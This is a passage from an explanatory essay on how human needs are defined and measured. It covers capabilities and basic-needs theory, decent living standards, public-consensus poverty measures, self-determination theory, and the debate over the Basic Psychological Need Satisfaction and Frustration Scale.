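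Sen also complained that a focus on needs treats people as passive recipients, whereas capabilities let them act. Fardell replies that people need to do things as well as have them, that nobody else can do many of these things for them, and that they can also need the freedom to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that freedom of choice sometimes doesn't matter. Engineers who bring clean water to a village, for example, have no reason to keep the polluted well open just to give the villagers a choice.

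Sen also pointed out that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. A woman with intestinal parasites gets less nourishment from a bowl of rice than her healthy neighbour does. This is a good objection to equal rations, but a needs theorist can reply that the woman needs more food, or treatment for the parasites. Fardell goes further and allows that people need different ends. One person may need to accomplish something to have a good life, while another, who is very prone to anxiety, may be better off without the strain. A public list can then name what members of a group generally need, even if some members do not need every item.

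Many capabilities don't matter much. Being able to buy a sports car is a capability, but hardly anyone thinks that people who lack it have a claim to help. Sen therefore picked out *basic capabilities*, those for reaching a minimum level of the most important functionings. Nussbaum listed ten central ones: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She holds that living with human dignity requires a certain level of each, and that having more of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. Fardell takes this to mean that people need all ten, whether or not Nussbaum uses the word "need". When the political theorists Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit adapted her list and interviewed people about disadvantage, some interviewees were more comfortable talking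 about "basic need" than about functionings.

Fardell makes a good case that the ideas of basic needs and capabilities are compatible. Choosing ten central capabilities, like choosing basic needs, means deciding what a decent life requires. But a notion of need that includes capabilities is harder to use, because an aid agency can count the wells in a district but has little to count when people have an option that nobody takes up.

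### From a need to a number

Social scientists usually measure basic needs by comparing what people have with a threshold, not by asking how they feel about it. For example, Doyal and Gough treat physical health as a basic need and protective housing as an intermediate need, because bad housing makes people ill. Crowding is one reason, since it spreads disease and deprives people of privacy. Researchers can use floor space as an indicator of crowding, but they then have to decide how much is enough.

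Doyal and Gough set the threshold at the smallest amount of an intermediate need that produces the best attainable level of health or autonomy. Suppose, with invented figures, that chest infections affect 12% of people with 5 square metres of space each, 8% of those with 8, 5% of those with 10, and 5% of those with 15. The threshold is then 10 square metres, because more space brings no further gain in health.

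Rao and Min propose 30 square metres for a household of up to three people and 10 more for each additional person. By this standard, a family of five needs 50 square metres, so a family that size living in 38 is 12 short. To set these numbers, Rao and Min used official minimums in Taiwan (7 to 13 square metres per person) and South Korea (12 for one person and 8 to 10 for each further one), the roughly 10 square metres per person at which middle-class Indian homes level off, and the average size of Chinese homes. They did not use infection rates. Their sources show what governments recommend and what people who can afford some choice end up with. Those figures may be close to the point where crowding stops doing harm, but nobody has shown that they are. Later researchers have used 15 square metres per person, which raises the same family's requirement to 75.

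The evidence behind other thresholds varies in the same way. Rao and Min's 50 litres of water per person a day comes from an estimate of how much people use for drinking, washing and cooking. Their nine years of schooling is the lower end of what most countries with compulsory education require. For health care they could find no accepted minimum length of life, so they looked for the point at which higher spending is no longer associated with longer lives. That happens at an average life expectancy of about 70 to 75 years, which the more efficient countries reach on $450 to $700 per person a year. Of the three thresholds, the one for health care is closest to Doyal and Gough's principle. But it uses national averages, and a country can average 74 years while many of its poorest people die much younger because they lack a doctor.

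### Letting the public decide

Experts set all of these thresholds. In 1983, Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley asked the British public to set one. They built on the work of the sociologist Peter Townsend, who had defined poverty as having too few resources to live in the way that is customary in one's society. Their method, which researchers in many countries have since adapted, has five steps:

1. Draw up a list of possessions and activities, such as a damp-free home, a warm coat and celebrations on special occasions.
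2. Ask a representative sample which of them are necessities that everyone should be able to afford.
3. Keep the items that more than half of the sample call necessities.
4. Ask people whether they have each item and, if they don't, whether they do not want it or cannot afford it.
5. Count as poor anyone who lacks three or more of the items for want of money.

In the second step, people judge what everyone should have rather than what they want for themselves. The fourth step is close to Sen's distinction between capability and functioning. Someone who could afford a holiday but prefers to stay at home has the capability without the functioning, and the researchers don't count that person as deprived.

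Both steps can go wrong. People tend to call necessary whatever they are used to, and a majority is unlikely to vote for something that only a few people need, such as a gluten-free diet or a wheelchair ramp. A widow who has not had a holiday for twenty years may say that she does not want one, because that is easier than wanting something she can't afford. Researchers will then record the lack of a holiday as her choice rather than as a sign of poverty. This error is likely to be most common among people who have been poor the longest.

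Researchers also choose the list that the public votes on. A South African project tried to reduce their influence by starting with 48 focus groups, according to Labour Research Service's *A decent living level for South Africa* (2021). The groups' members discussed which possessions, services and activities are part of an acceptable standard of living.

Ireland's Central Statistics Office counts people as deprived if they cannot afford two or more of eleven items, such as adequate heating and two pairs of strong shoes. Social Justice Ireland's *More than 807,800 forced to go without in 2025* reports that more than 807,800 people were deprived by this measure in 2025, including almost 236,000 children. If the office set the threshold at three items, as Mack and Lansley did, it would count fewer people as deprived even though nobody's circumstances had changed.

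Another method, Britain's Minimum Income Standard, gives the public more time. Groups of residents discuss what a household needs, and researchers work out what it would cost. *A Dignified Standard of Living in Mexico*, a pilot study of the same method, argues that a minimum should come from the experience of people living in the society, not from experts or politicians. Rao and Min object that what people describe as needs partly reflects comforts they are used to, so a British minimum may be a poor guide to what people require elsewhere.

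*The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (McElroy and O'Neill, 2024) compared the two kinds of minimum for Britain. Rao and Min's list omits computers, meals out, furniture, police, courts and care for children or the elderly. The British groups included furniture, occasional meals out and trips within the country. The final version of the paper (McElroy and O'Neill, 2025) estimates that the experts' minimum would take an 18-hour working week and 35 gigajoules of energy per person a year (a gigajoule is about 278 kilowatt-hours). The more generous minimum would take 46 hours and 73 gigajoules. British consumption now takes 65 hours, much of it worked abroad. Public opinion accounts for only part of the difference between the two minimums, because McElroy and O'Neill added items such as public administration and the upkeep of buildings and machinery. Still, it would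 be hard to live decently without some of what the expert list omits, such as a bed or a fire service.

### Decent living standards

Rao and Min wanted a list of goods that people need in every country, partly so that researchers could work out how much energy and material it would take to end poverty. A good qualifies for their list of decent living standards if it meets three conditions:

- It helps to meet at least one basic need or provide one basic capability.
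- It doesn't stop anyone from meeting their needs.
- It is either the only thing that will do, or the one that an overwhelming majority own or want in every country where people can get it and afford it.

Alcohol would fail the second condition no matter how popular it was. No particular diet meets the third condition, so the list specifies nutrients and local people choose which foods provide them.

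The case for including refrigerators is weaker. Rao and Min concede that people in many cities can buy fresh food daily and may not strictly need one. They include refrigerators anyway, because almost every household in rich countries has one, as do more than 90% of urban households above a certain income in China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Popularity is a sensible way to choose when several satisfiers would do and a planner must pick one. But the list of needs then includes some things mainly because nearly everyone wants them.

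Hoffmann, Patange and colleagues, in *Subnational survey data reveal persistent gaps in living standards*, applied ten such standards to household surveys from 75 low- and middle-income countries. They set their results beside two more familiar measures of poverty, an income line and the Multidimensional Poverty Index:

| Measure | Whom it covers | Share who fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Income below $2.15 a day | People in developing countries | About 10% |
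| Multidimensional Poverty Index | People in developing countries | About 18% |
| Lacking a third of the ten standards | Households in 75 countries | 63.6% |
| Lacking at least one of the ten standards | Households in 75 countries | 94.9% |

The last figure, 94.9%, is high in large part because it includes every household that lacked even one standard. Modern means of preparing and storing food were missing in 72.2% of households, so the overall figure could not have been lower than that. By comparison, 21.3% of households had a member with signs of poor nutrition. A family that eats well but has no refrigerator is counted the same way as a family that is going hungry. The 94.9% is therefore a poor guide to how many people are in serious need, though the separate figures for food, housing, sanitation and health care are informative.

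Income lines err in the other direction. The UN now uses a line of $3.00 a day, and the UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* puts 826 million people, again about 10% of the world's population, below it in 2026. Many people above that line still cannot see a doctor or get clean water, because there is no affordable clinic or piped water nearby.

The Multidimensional Poverty Index uses ten indicators of health, education and living standards. According to *The global Multidimensional Poverty Index*, the designers considered 33 new or alternative indicators when they revised the index in 2018 but changed only five, largely because many countries had no data for the others. The index therefore leaves out any need that no existing survey covers, however important. It also counts a radio, a telephone or a refrigerator towards the same indicator. Hoffmann and colleagues treat these separately,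 because a refrigerator doesn't help someone who needs to call a relative. Their method follows the theory of needs more closely here, because it treats two things as interchangeable only if they serve the same need.

Estimates of the energy required for decent living now broadly agree. Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag (2025), in *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?*, use a minimum of 17 to 30 gigajoules per person a year, depending mainly on climate and how far people have to travel. The average minimum is 22 gigajoules per person, while the world uses 55. Half of the countries studied still use too little, given how unequal consumption is within them. India, for example, uses an average of 17 gigajoules per person, and its minimum is 20.5. At India's level of inequality, average use would have to be about 1.85 times the minimum, or 38 gigajoules, for the poorest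 tenth to reach it.

Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues (2026), in *Future Energy and Material Scenarios Based on Decent Living Standards*, reviewed 96 studies and also concluded that giving everyone a decent minimum would take less energy than people already use for consumption beyond that minimum. They found that the estimates disagree most about transport. Their *Water, land, materials, and emissions for providing decent living standards* sets the transport threshold between 3,549 and 15,000 kilometres per person a year, depending on the country. Some of that distance is due to geography, and some is due to planners putting homes far from jobs and shops. People who live in such places need the transport, but for society as a whole, building homes closer to work would be another satisfier.

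The experts' lists have also grown. *Energy requirements for securing wellbeing in Switzerland* adds cleaning products, public indoor space, security and research, on the grounds that people clearly require them to meet needs such as social participation. These additions correct omissions, but they show how much the minimum depends on what researchers think to include.

Doyal and Gough's list includes close relationships, and Braybrooke's includes companionship, but neither need can be measured as a quantity, the way water can be measured in litres. Rao and Min cover only the means of social contact, such as phones and public spaces, because they think psychological well-being depends much more on how people treat one another than on what they own. A researcher can record that a widower has a phone, and perhaps how often he uses it, but has to ask him to find out whether he feels close to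 anyone.

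## Psychological needs from Maslow to self-determination theory

Suppose a widower has been alone for so long that he no longer phones anyone or wants visitors. Whether he still needs company depends on what a psychological need is, and psychologists have used the term in two ways. Some mean a motive that drives people to act, and this man no longer has much of a motive to see anyone. Others mean something like a nutrient, which people fare badly without whether or not they seek it, in which case he may need company as much as ever.

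The American psychologist Henry Murray defined a need in 1938 as a force in the brain that organises perception, thought and action to change an unsatisfying situation. His long list of needs included abasement, acquisitiveness and dominance, and plenty of people are healthy without satisfying any of these. The psychologists Deci and Ryan, whose self-determination theory (SDT) treats needs as nutrients, object in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (2000) that a reader could replace "need" in Murray's definition with "motive", "desire" or "goal" and lose nothing.

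Later researchers in Murray's tradition, such as David McClelland, studied how strongly different people feel needs for achievement, power and affiliation. The strength of a motive can help predict what someone will do, but it is a poor guide to welfare needs, because a person may crave power and be no worse off without it.

The experimental psychologist Clark Hull described needs more narrowly. In 1943 he proposed that needs such as those for food and water are deficits in the body's tissues, which both push an animal to act and harm its health if it doesn't correct them. This works well for thirst but badly for curiosity and play, since a toddler who empties a cupboard to see what is inside is not obviously correcting a deficit.

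### Maslow's order of needs

Maslow's *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943) divides needs into five groups, which are physiological needs such as food, then safety, love, esteem, and self-actualisation, or becoming everything one can be. Someone who lacks all of these will mostly want food. Once they eat regularly, they worry mainly about safety, and once they feel safe, they begin to miss friends or a partner. These needs are motives, because a need stops motivating once it is satisfied. In Maslow's theory love is also a nutrient, because he thought a lack of it was the most common root of serious maladjustment.

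Maslow claimed that a person deprived of two needs will want the more basic one, though they may not act on it. A hunger striker, for example, may want food more than anything and still refuse it. He thought a need could appear before the more basic ones were completely satisfied. As an illustration, he guessed that the average citizen was 85% satisfied in physiological needs, 70% in safety, 50% in love, 40% in self-esteem and 10% in self-actualisation. He also listed exceptions to the order, including people who keep creating although their other needs are unmet, and people who, after long unemployment, are content just to have enough to eat.

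Maslow made so many allowances that it is hard to say what behaviour would count against his theory. He drew it mainly from clinical experience and presented it as a programme for future research. Ed Diener, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, later complained that students learned the theory but rarely heard of any evidence for it.

In 2011, Diener and Louis Tay tested Maslow's theory on Gallup World Poll data from 123 countries. Between 2005 and 2010, the poll asked people about money, food, shelter, safety, social support, whether they felt respected and whether they directed their own lives. They compared the answers with how people rated their lives and how they had been feeling. According to the University of Illinois, they found that people whose higher needs were met tended to report more positive feelings and enjoyment of life, even when they lacked basic necessities.

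This is fairly good evidence against the idea that friendship does little for hungry people, though cheerful people may also find it easier to make friends. It is weaker evidence against Maslow's actual claim, because he predicted what deprived people would want most, whereas Tay and Diener measured how people felt. A hungry woman might think about little but food and still be happier for having a friend. If needs are like nutrients, her happiness is better evidence of what she needs than her thoughts are.

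### The need to belong

Baumeister and Leary (1995), in *The Need to Belong*, pointed out that Maslow's influential writing on belonging included neither original data nor a review of earlier findings. They proposed a more precise hypothesis, that everyone needs a minimum number of lasting, positive relationships, with frequent and mostly pleasant contact between people who continue to care about each other's welfare. Daily chats with friendly strangers would not satisfy this need, nor would a loving family that lives abroad and never calls.

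According to Baumeister and Leary, an unsatisfied want may upset someone for a while, but an unsatisfied need leads to illness, disturbed behaviour or other lasting trouble. They also expected the need to belong to resemble hunger in some ways. People would look for new friends less once they had enough, and a new friend would eventually make up for the loss of an old one.

Baumeister and Leary reviewed existing research and found that people form bonds readily, resist breaking them, and tend to have worse health and adjustment when they lack close relationships. They also argued that natural selection would have favoured people who disliked being alone, because people in groups could share food, defend themselves and look after children. That is plausible, but a similar argument could be made for almost any useful motive, including a liking for power. More helpfully, they said their hypothesis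 would be false if many people lived happy, healthy lives in isolation, or if many had no reaction when they were about to gain or lose a relationship.

### How Deci and Ryan arrived at three needs

SDT did not begin as a theory of needs. It began with research on *intrinsic motivation*, the tendency to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. In a typical experiment, researchers pay some people to work on an enjoyable puzzle and pay others nothing. They then leave everyone free to do as they like and see who goes back to the puzzle. Ryan and Deci, in *Brick by Brick*, recount that in Deci's early experiments payment could make people less interested in an activity they already enjoyed, while praise for doing it well could maintain or increase their interest. The theory then grew in stages:

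1. Threats, surveillance and controlling language also reduced intrinsic motivation, and a meaningful choice usually increased it. Some rewards did no harm, apparently because people took them as information about how well they were doing and not as pressure. Ryan and Deci explained these results by a need for *autonomy*, the experience of acting willingly.
2. Positive feedback worked by making people feel capable, which pointed to a need for *competence*, the experience of being effective. Feeling capable was not enough if people also felt controlled.
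3. Researchers then studied how people come to value things they don't enjoy, as a child may come to care about doing homework. People take on such values more fully when they feel close to whoever is encouraging them. This brought in *relatedness*, the experience of closeness to others and of mattering to them.
4. The same three experiences turned out to predict well-being in general, as well as motivation.

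Deci and Ryan define needs as innate psychological "nutriments" essential for growth, integrity and well-being, and compare them to a plant's need for water. Plants flourish with water and wither without it, and we can identify psychological needs in the same way, by how people fare with and without them. A need can matter to people even when they aren't trying to satisfy it. A man who plays the piano in the evening does so for the music, not to feel competent, but he wouldn't enjoy it if someone forced him to play or if the piece were too hard for him.

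They also have an explanation for the widower, who may have stopped wanting company because he went without it for so long. Hunger gets stronger the longer it lasts, but people whose psychological needs are blocked often adapt by withdrawing or pursuing a substitute, which can leave them worse off. This is plausible, but then behaviour can't tell us much about whether the need exists, because a lonely person confirms the theory whether they look for company or give up. The case for each need therefore depends on what happens to people when it isn't met.

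Deci and Ryan claim that nobody develops in a fully healthy way if any of the three needs is neglected, even someone who doesn't value it. Murray's needs clearly fail this test, because many people thrive with little power and few possessions. Researchers disagree about whether autonomy passes it in every culture.

### Ten candidates compared

The early experiments were unlikely to reveal a need for safety, because people solving puzzles in a university laboratory are usually safe, fed and free to leave. In 2001, Kennon Sheldon and colleagues compared SDT's three needs with seven others: security, self-esteem, self-actualisation or meaning, pleasure or stimulation, physical thriving, popularity or influence, and money or luxury.

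In three studies, participants described the most satisfying event of some recent period and rated how far each of the ten had been part of it. The researchers also checked which ratings went with good feelings about the event. The studies covered several time frames, included American and South Korean samples, and also asked about unsatisfying events. Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020), in *Basic psychological need theory*, report that autonomy, competence and relatedness were among the top five for both satisfying and unsatisfying events, and that each was separately related to how people felt. Money, popularity and physical thriving mattered less.

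The comparison shows that SDT's needs are prominent in experiences that people remember as good or bad, but the lower-ranked candidates may still be needs. People need a working body, for example, yet physical thriving ranked low, probably because few people would name a month of ordinary good health as their most satisfying event. The method is likely to miss any need that people meet every day without noticing.

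Self-esteem also did well, although SDT doesn't count it as a need. SDT's defenders therefore have to explain why doing well is enough to qualify competence as a need but not self-esteem.

### The nine criteria

Vansteenkiste and colleagues set out nine criteria for a basic need. Five are fundamental:

1. *Psychological*: it concerns how the mind functions, not the body.
2. *Essential*: satisfying it contributes to growth and well-being, and frustrating it predicts ill-being and problem behaviour.
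3. *Inherent*: it is part of human nature, and evolved because meeting it was an advantage.
4. *Distinct*: it involves its own kind of experience, and does not arise only because some other need is frustrated.
5. *Universal*: satisfaction and frustration affect everyone, regardless of culture, personality or how much they value the need.

Four more follow from these:

6. *Pervasive*: its effects appear in thought, feeling and behaviour, and in the body.
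7. *Content-specific*: people can describe particular experiences in which it is satisfied or frustrated.
8. *Directional*: it leads people to seek what satisfies it and to react when something blocks it.
9. *Explanatory*: it helps to explain why some surroundings are good for people and others bad, such as why children do worse with controlling parents.

*Frustration* here means more than a lack of satisfaction. A new employee whose colleagues don't know him yet has little relatedness at work, but if they deliberately exclude him, his need for relatedness is frustrated. When researchers measured the two separately in athletes, frustration predicted burnout and other problems better than low satisfaction did.

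The criterion of distinctness rules out self-esteem as a basic need. Vansteenkiste and colleagues argue that people worry about their worth mainly when one of the three needs is frustrated, and that self-esteem is largely a result of having those needs met. They treat meaning and self-actualisation as results too.

### Novelty

The desire for new experiences is psychological, and two teams published evidence in 2020 that it is essential. González-Cutre and colleagues found that novelty was related to well-being even after controlling for the three existing needs, and that people who felt deprived of it were worse off. Bagheri and Milyavskaya, who studied variety as well as novelty, got similar results and added experiments with short written scenarios, in which blocking novelty and variety lowered well-being. A scenario is a weak substitute for months of monotony, but the criterion requires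 results of this kind.

A taste for novelty could have evolved because explorers find new food, but that possibility alone does not show that the taste is inherent. Bagheri and Milyavskaya found that people's answers about novelty and variety were statistically distinct from their answers about the other needs. This shows that people can tell the experiences apart, but novelty may still be partly a by-product of intrinsic motivation, because people who find something interesting tend to explore it.

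The two teams disagree about whether the need for novelty is universal. Bagheri and Milyavskaya found the same benefits whether or not people liked novelty, while González-Cutre and colleagues found some sign that the benefits depended on a person's openness to experience. Novelty would fail the universality criterion if it mattered only to adventurous people.

Novelty easily meets two of the remaining four criteria, because people can describe new experiences and do seek them out. But its known benefits are mostly emotional and may fade quickly, so nobody has shown that they are pervasive. Researchers have also done little work on how parents, teachers or employers might satisfy or frustrate a need for novelty, so the proposed need explains little so far. Vansteenkiste and colleagues call the evidence promising but not decisive.

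### Beneficence

Beneficence, the sense of doing good to others, looked like a stronger candidate. It is psychological, people can easily describe it, and many go out of their way to experience it. Frank Martela and Richard Ryan had found that it predicted well-being and a sense of meaning even after accounting for the three needs. It also seems possible to explain in evolutionary terms, because members of a group gain from helping one another.

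Beneficence failed on the other half of the essential criterion. In a 2020 study, Martela and Ryan measured the frustration of beneficence as the feeling of having a bad effect on other people. That feeling was associated with several kinds of ill-being, but it did not predict them once the frustration of autonomy, competence and relatedness was taken into account. They concluded that beneficence may enhance well-being without being a basic need. Vansteenkiste and colleagues suggest that it could be the giving side of relatedness, in which case it would not be distinct either.

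Ryan was prepared to reject a candidate need that he had helped to promote, which is to the theory's credit. The test is less convincing, because Martela and Ryan defined the frustration of beneficence as having a bad effect on people, which is not the same as being unable to do them good. If beneficence were a need, a retired nurse whose family won't let her help with anything would have hers frustrated, but the definition would miss her because she harms nobody.

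### The dispute over security

SDT differs most from other lists of needs in leaving out security. Doyal and Gough include economic security and security in childhood, Max-Neef includes protection, and Maslow placed safety second only to physiological needs. Vansteenkiste and colleagues treat the desire for security as a substitute that typically becomes prominent when controlling, uncaring or overly demanding surroundings frustrate SDT's three needs. An employee with a bullying manager, for example, may come to care about little except keeping her job. If the manager began to listen to her and support her, she would probably worry less about her job, so on this view security is not a separate need.

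Maslow based his case largely on children. Loud noises and sudden loss of support frighten infants. Older children like a predictable routine, and after an illness they may have nightmares and want reassurance for days. Even children rejected by their parents cling to them, and Maslow thought they did this more for protection than in hope of love. But he also wrote that children from loving, unthreatening families do not ordinarily react so strongly, which fits SDT's view fairly well.

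A feeling of security is psychological, and the behaviour of infants suggests that the need for it is inherent and universal. Prolonged insecurity makes people miserable, and they try hard to escape it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the need for security is distinct from other needs.

People think about security mainly when things are going badly, but this gives SDT little support, because they also think about food mainly when they are hungry, and Maslow expected safety to work the same way. SDT's defenders have to show that people want security *because* something has frustrated their autonomy, competence or relatedness. That is plausible for the bullied employee. But fear may also ruin the sleep and health of a doctor in a city under bombardment who chose her work, does it well and lives with a family she loves, and the explanation is much less plausible for her.

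A defender could reply that the doctor lacks physical safety, which is not a psychological need. But months of fear harm her even if no bomb ever hits her street. The defender might say instead that the bombing frustrates her autonomy, since she never agreed to it. But then autonomy would cover every unwelcome event, and hardly any other need would be distinct from it.

Separating conditions from experiences resolves part of the dispute. The policy lists mainly cover conditions, such as a reliable income, which people can need even if a craving for certainty is often a reaction to bad treatment. To find out whether the *feeling* of security is a need, researchers could test whether people who are under threat but have the other three needs well met fare worse than people who are safe. Tay and Diener found that most of the links between SDT's needs and well-being held up after they allowed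 for income, food, shelter, safety and respect. So autonomy, competence and relatedness are not merely signs of being safe, but safety could still be a need as well.

### Whether the criteria exclude enough

Beneficence strongly predicts well-being, yet the criteria exclude it. If researchers applied only the essential criterion, they would admit many more needs. Mike Prentice and colleagues have proposed morality, meaning the sense that one is a moral person, as a fourth need. They found that it was common in people's accounts of satisfying and meaningful events, and that it helped explain how people felt about those events even after controlling for the three existing needs. Self-esteem would probably meet the criterion too, because feeling good about oneself is so close to well-being that it would almost certainly predict it.

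The distinctness criterion therefore accounts for most of the exclusions, and it is harder to test. For example, a pupil's self-esteem may grow from feeling capable, but it may also make the pupil feel more capable. A survey that measures both at once can't show which comes first. SDT's view that self-esteem is a result may well be right, but it needs evidence about which changes first, for example from studies that follow the same people for years.

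Vansteenkiste and colleagues suggest dividing the existing needs into facets instead of adding new ones. Relatedness might then cover giving as well as receiving care, harmony within groups, and even a connection with nature. This keeps the list short, but if every successful candidate for a new need can be made a facet of an existing one, the number of needs will stay at three whatever the evidence shows.

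The criteria also do not specify how large an effect has to be, how long it has to last or how many cultures researchers have to study. Two researchers could accept all nine criteria, look at the same results on novelty, and disagree about whether it is a need. Vansteenkiste and colleagues recommend patience and wide-ranging evidence before anyone adds a need. That is sensible, but it favours the three needs already on the list, because any new one has to explain something that those three do not.

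SDT also runs some risk of circularity. Its founders hold that people naturally develop towards greater integration, and Vansteenkiste and colleagues describe the three needs as integral to the idea of a fully functioning person. If someone who lacks autonomy does not count as fully functioning, then everyone who functions fully has autonomy by definition. To avoid this, researchers have to assess how well people are doing with measures that do not already include the needs, such as health or symptoms of depression.

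Deci and Ryan claimed in 2000 that nobody thrives unless they have autonomy, competence and relatedness. Looking for exceptions tests this claim more strictly than any correlation does. A monk who thrives after forty years of the same routine would be good evidence that novelty is not a basic need, and people who thrive with very little autonomy would be equally good evidence that autonomy is not one. To find such people, researchers need to measure how much autonomy a person experiences, which they mostly do with questionnaires.

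## Measuring psychological needs by questionnaire

The questionnaire that researchers use most for SDT's needs is the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014), in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, introduced it. It has 24 statements, and people rate how true each one is of their life at the moment, from 1 ("not true at all") to 5 ("completely true"). Each need has four statements about satisfaction and four about frustration, such as these:

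| Need | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | "I feel my choices express who I really am" | "I feel pressured to do too many things" |
| Competence | "I feel capable at what I do" | "I feel insecure about my abilities" |
| Relatedness | "I feel that the people I care about also care about me" | "I feel excluded from the group I want to belong to" |

Researchers average each group of four answers to get six scores, called subscales. The scale's manual, *The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS)* (Van der Kaap-Deeder, Soenens and colleagues, 2020), describes several ways to combine them. A researcher can keep all six, or use one score for satisfaction and one for frustration, one score for each need, or a single total. To put satisfaction and frustration into the same score, the researcher first subtracts each frustration answer from 6, so that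 a 5 becomes a 1. *Web-Based Formal Versus Informal Mindfulness Programs for University Students*, a clinical trial, did this and then averaged all 24 answers.

The scale measures frustration separately because, in SDT, it is more than a lack of satisfaction. Van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues expect people with high frustration to have low satisfaction, since someone who feels like a failure can hardly feel effective. But they do not expect people with low satisfaction always to have high frustration, so the two scores should be only moderately related.

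### Building and testing the scale

Seven researchers with Belgian, American or Chinese backgrounds took 21 statements from three earlier questionnaires and wrote another 21. They worked in English, Dutch and Chinese at the same time to find wording that suited all three. Translators then put the English version into Chinese, Dutch and Spanish, and other translators put these back into English to check for changes in meaning. The researchers gave the 42 statements to 1,051 university students in the American Midwest, Beijing, Flanders and Lima, and used the answers to choose the final 24.

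One reason for a new scale was that an older one had poor *reliability*, meaning that its results were not very consistent. In an earlier study of Belgian and Chinese students, Chen and colleagues had used three statements per need. The Chinese students' answers to the three autonomy statements barely agreed with one another. The usual measure of this agreement is Cronbach's alpha. If all the items vary about equally, it depends only on the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*:

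α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A correlation of 0 means that two sets of answers are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The Chinese students' alpha for autonomy was 0.47, which implies an average correlation of only about 0.23. *The Role of Videogame Micro-Transactions in the Relationship Between Motivations, Problem Gaming*, a later study that used the new scale, reports subscale alphas ranging from 0.64 to 0.89 across the four countries. Each subscale has four items, so those alphas imply average correlations of about 0.31 and 0.67.

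Alpha also rises with the number of items. An average correlation of 0.31 gives an alpha of 0.64 for four items but about 0.92 for 24, the same as the total score's alpha in the mindfulness trial. The total score can therefore have a high alpha even when the items are only fairly weakly correlated. A scale can also be reliable without measuring the right thing. Answers to four questions about shyness could correlate strongly with one another and still be a poor measure of loneliness.

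Researchers use *factor analysis* to find groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together. They treat each group as a sign of one underlying quantity, called a factor. The new scale has six factors, one for each subscale.

Chen and colleagues then compared the scores with those from other questionnaires. Satisfaction of each need predicted life satisfaction and vitality, even after controlling for the other two needs, and frustration of each need predicted symptoms of depression. These links were about equally strong in all four countries, and about as strong whether or not students particularly wanted more satisfaction of a need. The earlier study had found no separate link between relatedness and well-being. The new result may be due to the better scale, but Chen and colleagues had also changed the well-being measures and added two countries.

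### Whether the scale measures frustration

Suppose a woman answers 4 to all 24 statements. Her satisfaction and frustration scores are both 4. If a researcher reverses her frustration answers, each 4 becomes a 2, and her combined average is 3, the same as that of someone who answers 3 to every statement.

The woman may really be both satisfied and frustrated. A nurse, for instance, can love her work and feel close to her colleagues while a manager bullies her. Or the woman may tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. The second explanation seems more likely, because she agreed both that she is confident she can do things well and that she seriously doubts that she can.

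If she does have this habit, averaging corrects for it. Let *t* be her real level on a need, and let *a* be the amount that her habit adds to every answer. If frustration is just the opposite of satisfaction, her scores are:

- satisfaction: *t* + *a* = 4
- frustration: (6 − *t*) + *a* = 4

Solving these gives *a* = 1 and *t* = 3. Her combined score of 3 is then correct, and her separate scores are each a point too high. But if she really is both satisfied and frustrated, the combined score doesn't show this. The right way to score her answers depends on whether the scale measures two things or one.

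Murphy, Watts and colleagues (2023) analysed eight samples and concluded that the scale probably does not measure need frustration. They argue that the six factors appear mainly because all the satisfaction statements are favourable and all the frustration statements are unfavourable. The following invented statements about relatedness show the problem:

| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
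| About satisfaction | "I feel close to people" | "I don't feel close to anyone" |
| About frustration | "Nobody shuts me out" | "People shut me out" |

The scale has favourable statements about satisfaction and unfavourable ones about frustration, but no unfavourable statements about satisfaction or favourable ones about frustration. If the answers form two groups, it may be because closeness and exclusion are different experiences, because people respond differently to pleasant and unpleasant statements, or both. Researchers could find out by including all four kinds of statement. If frustration is separate from satisfaction, answers to "Nobody shuts me out" should be more closely related to answers to "People shut me out" than to answers to "I feel close to people".

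Payne and Schimmack (2025), in *Need satisfaction and frustration are not distinct*, also conclude that the scale measures three needs, each ranging from frustrated to satisfied. They warn against drawing conclusions from differences between a person's satisfaction and frustration scores.

Some of the frustration statements also fit SDT's definition badly. Being excluded from a group clearly blocks a need, but the relatedness statement "I feel the relationships I have are just superficial" could be true of someone whom nobody has rejected. Feeling insecure about one's abilities is also very close to the opposite of feeling capable.

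Marsh, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Psychological Needs Under Constrained Autonomy*, defend the distinction. Ryan helped to develop the scale as well as the theory. The researchers used answers from 1,950 Australian school leaders, about half of whom took part in both 2018 and 2019, and compared three ways of grouping the statements:

| Grouping | Factors | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| All satisfaction together, all frustration together | 2 | 0.798 |
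| One factor for each need | 3 | 0.912 |
| Satisfaction and frustration of each need | 6 | 0.991 |

The fit index gets closer to 1 as a grouping better reproduces the pattern in people's answers. Researchers often accept values of about 0.90 or more, so three factors are tolerable, but six are clearly better. The paper does not cite Murphy and colleagues, and this result does not answer their argument, because six factors will also fit better than three if people respond differently to favourable and unfavourable statements. Neither of the rival groupings allowed for this effect of wording.

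Marsh and colleagues also found that the six scores were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.70 between scores on the same subscale a year apart. Wording could partly explain this too, because someone who agrees with every statement one year may well do so the next.

Their results do make one version of the wording explanation unlikely. In any one year, satisfaction and frustration of the same need had an average correlation of about 0.66, ignoring the minus sign. Their method removes random error, so if the two were exact opposites and nothing else affected the answers, the figure would be 1. A general habit of agreeing would reduce it, because the habit raises both scores. But the same habit would also affect the correlations between different needs, and a rough calculation shows by how much:

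1. The habit makes satisfaction of one need look more closely related to satisfaction of another, and does the same for frustration. These correlations averaged 0.42.
2. It makes satisfaction of one need look *less* closely related to frustration of another. These correlations averaged 0.33, again ignoring the sign.
3. If the habit adds as much to the first figure as it takes from the second, it accounts for half the gap between them, or about 0.045.
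4. It would take twice that amount from the correlation between satisfaction and frustration of the same need, reducing it from 1 to about 0.91.

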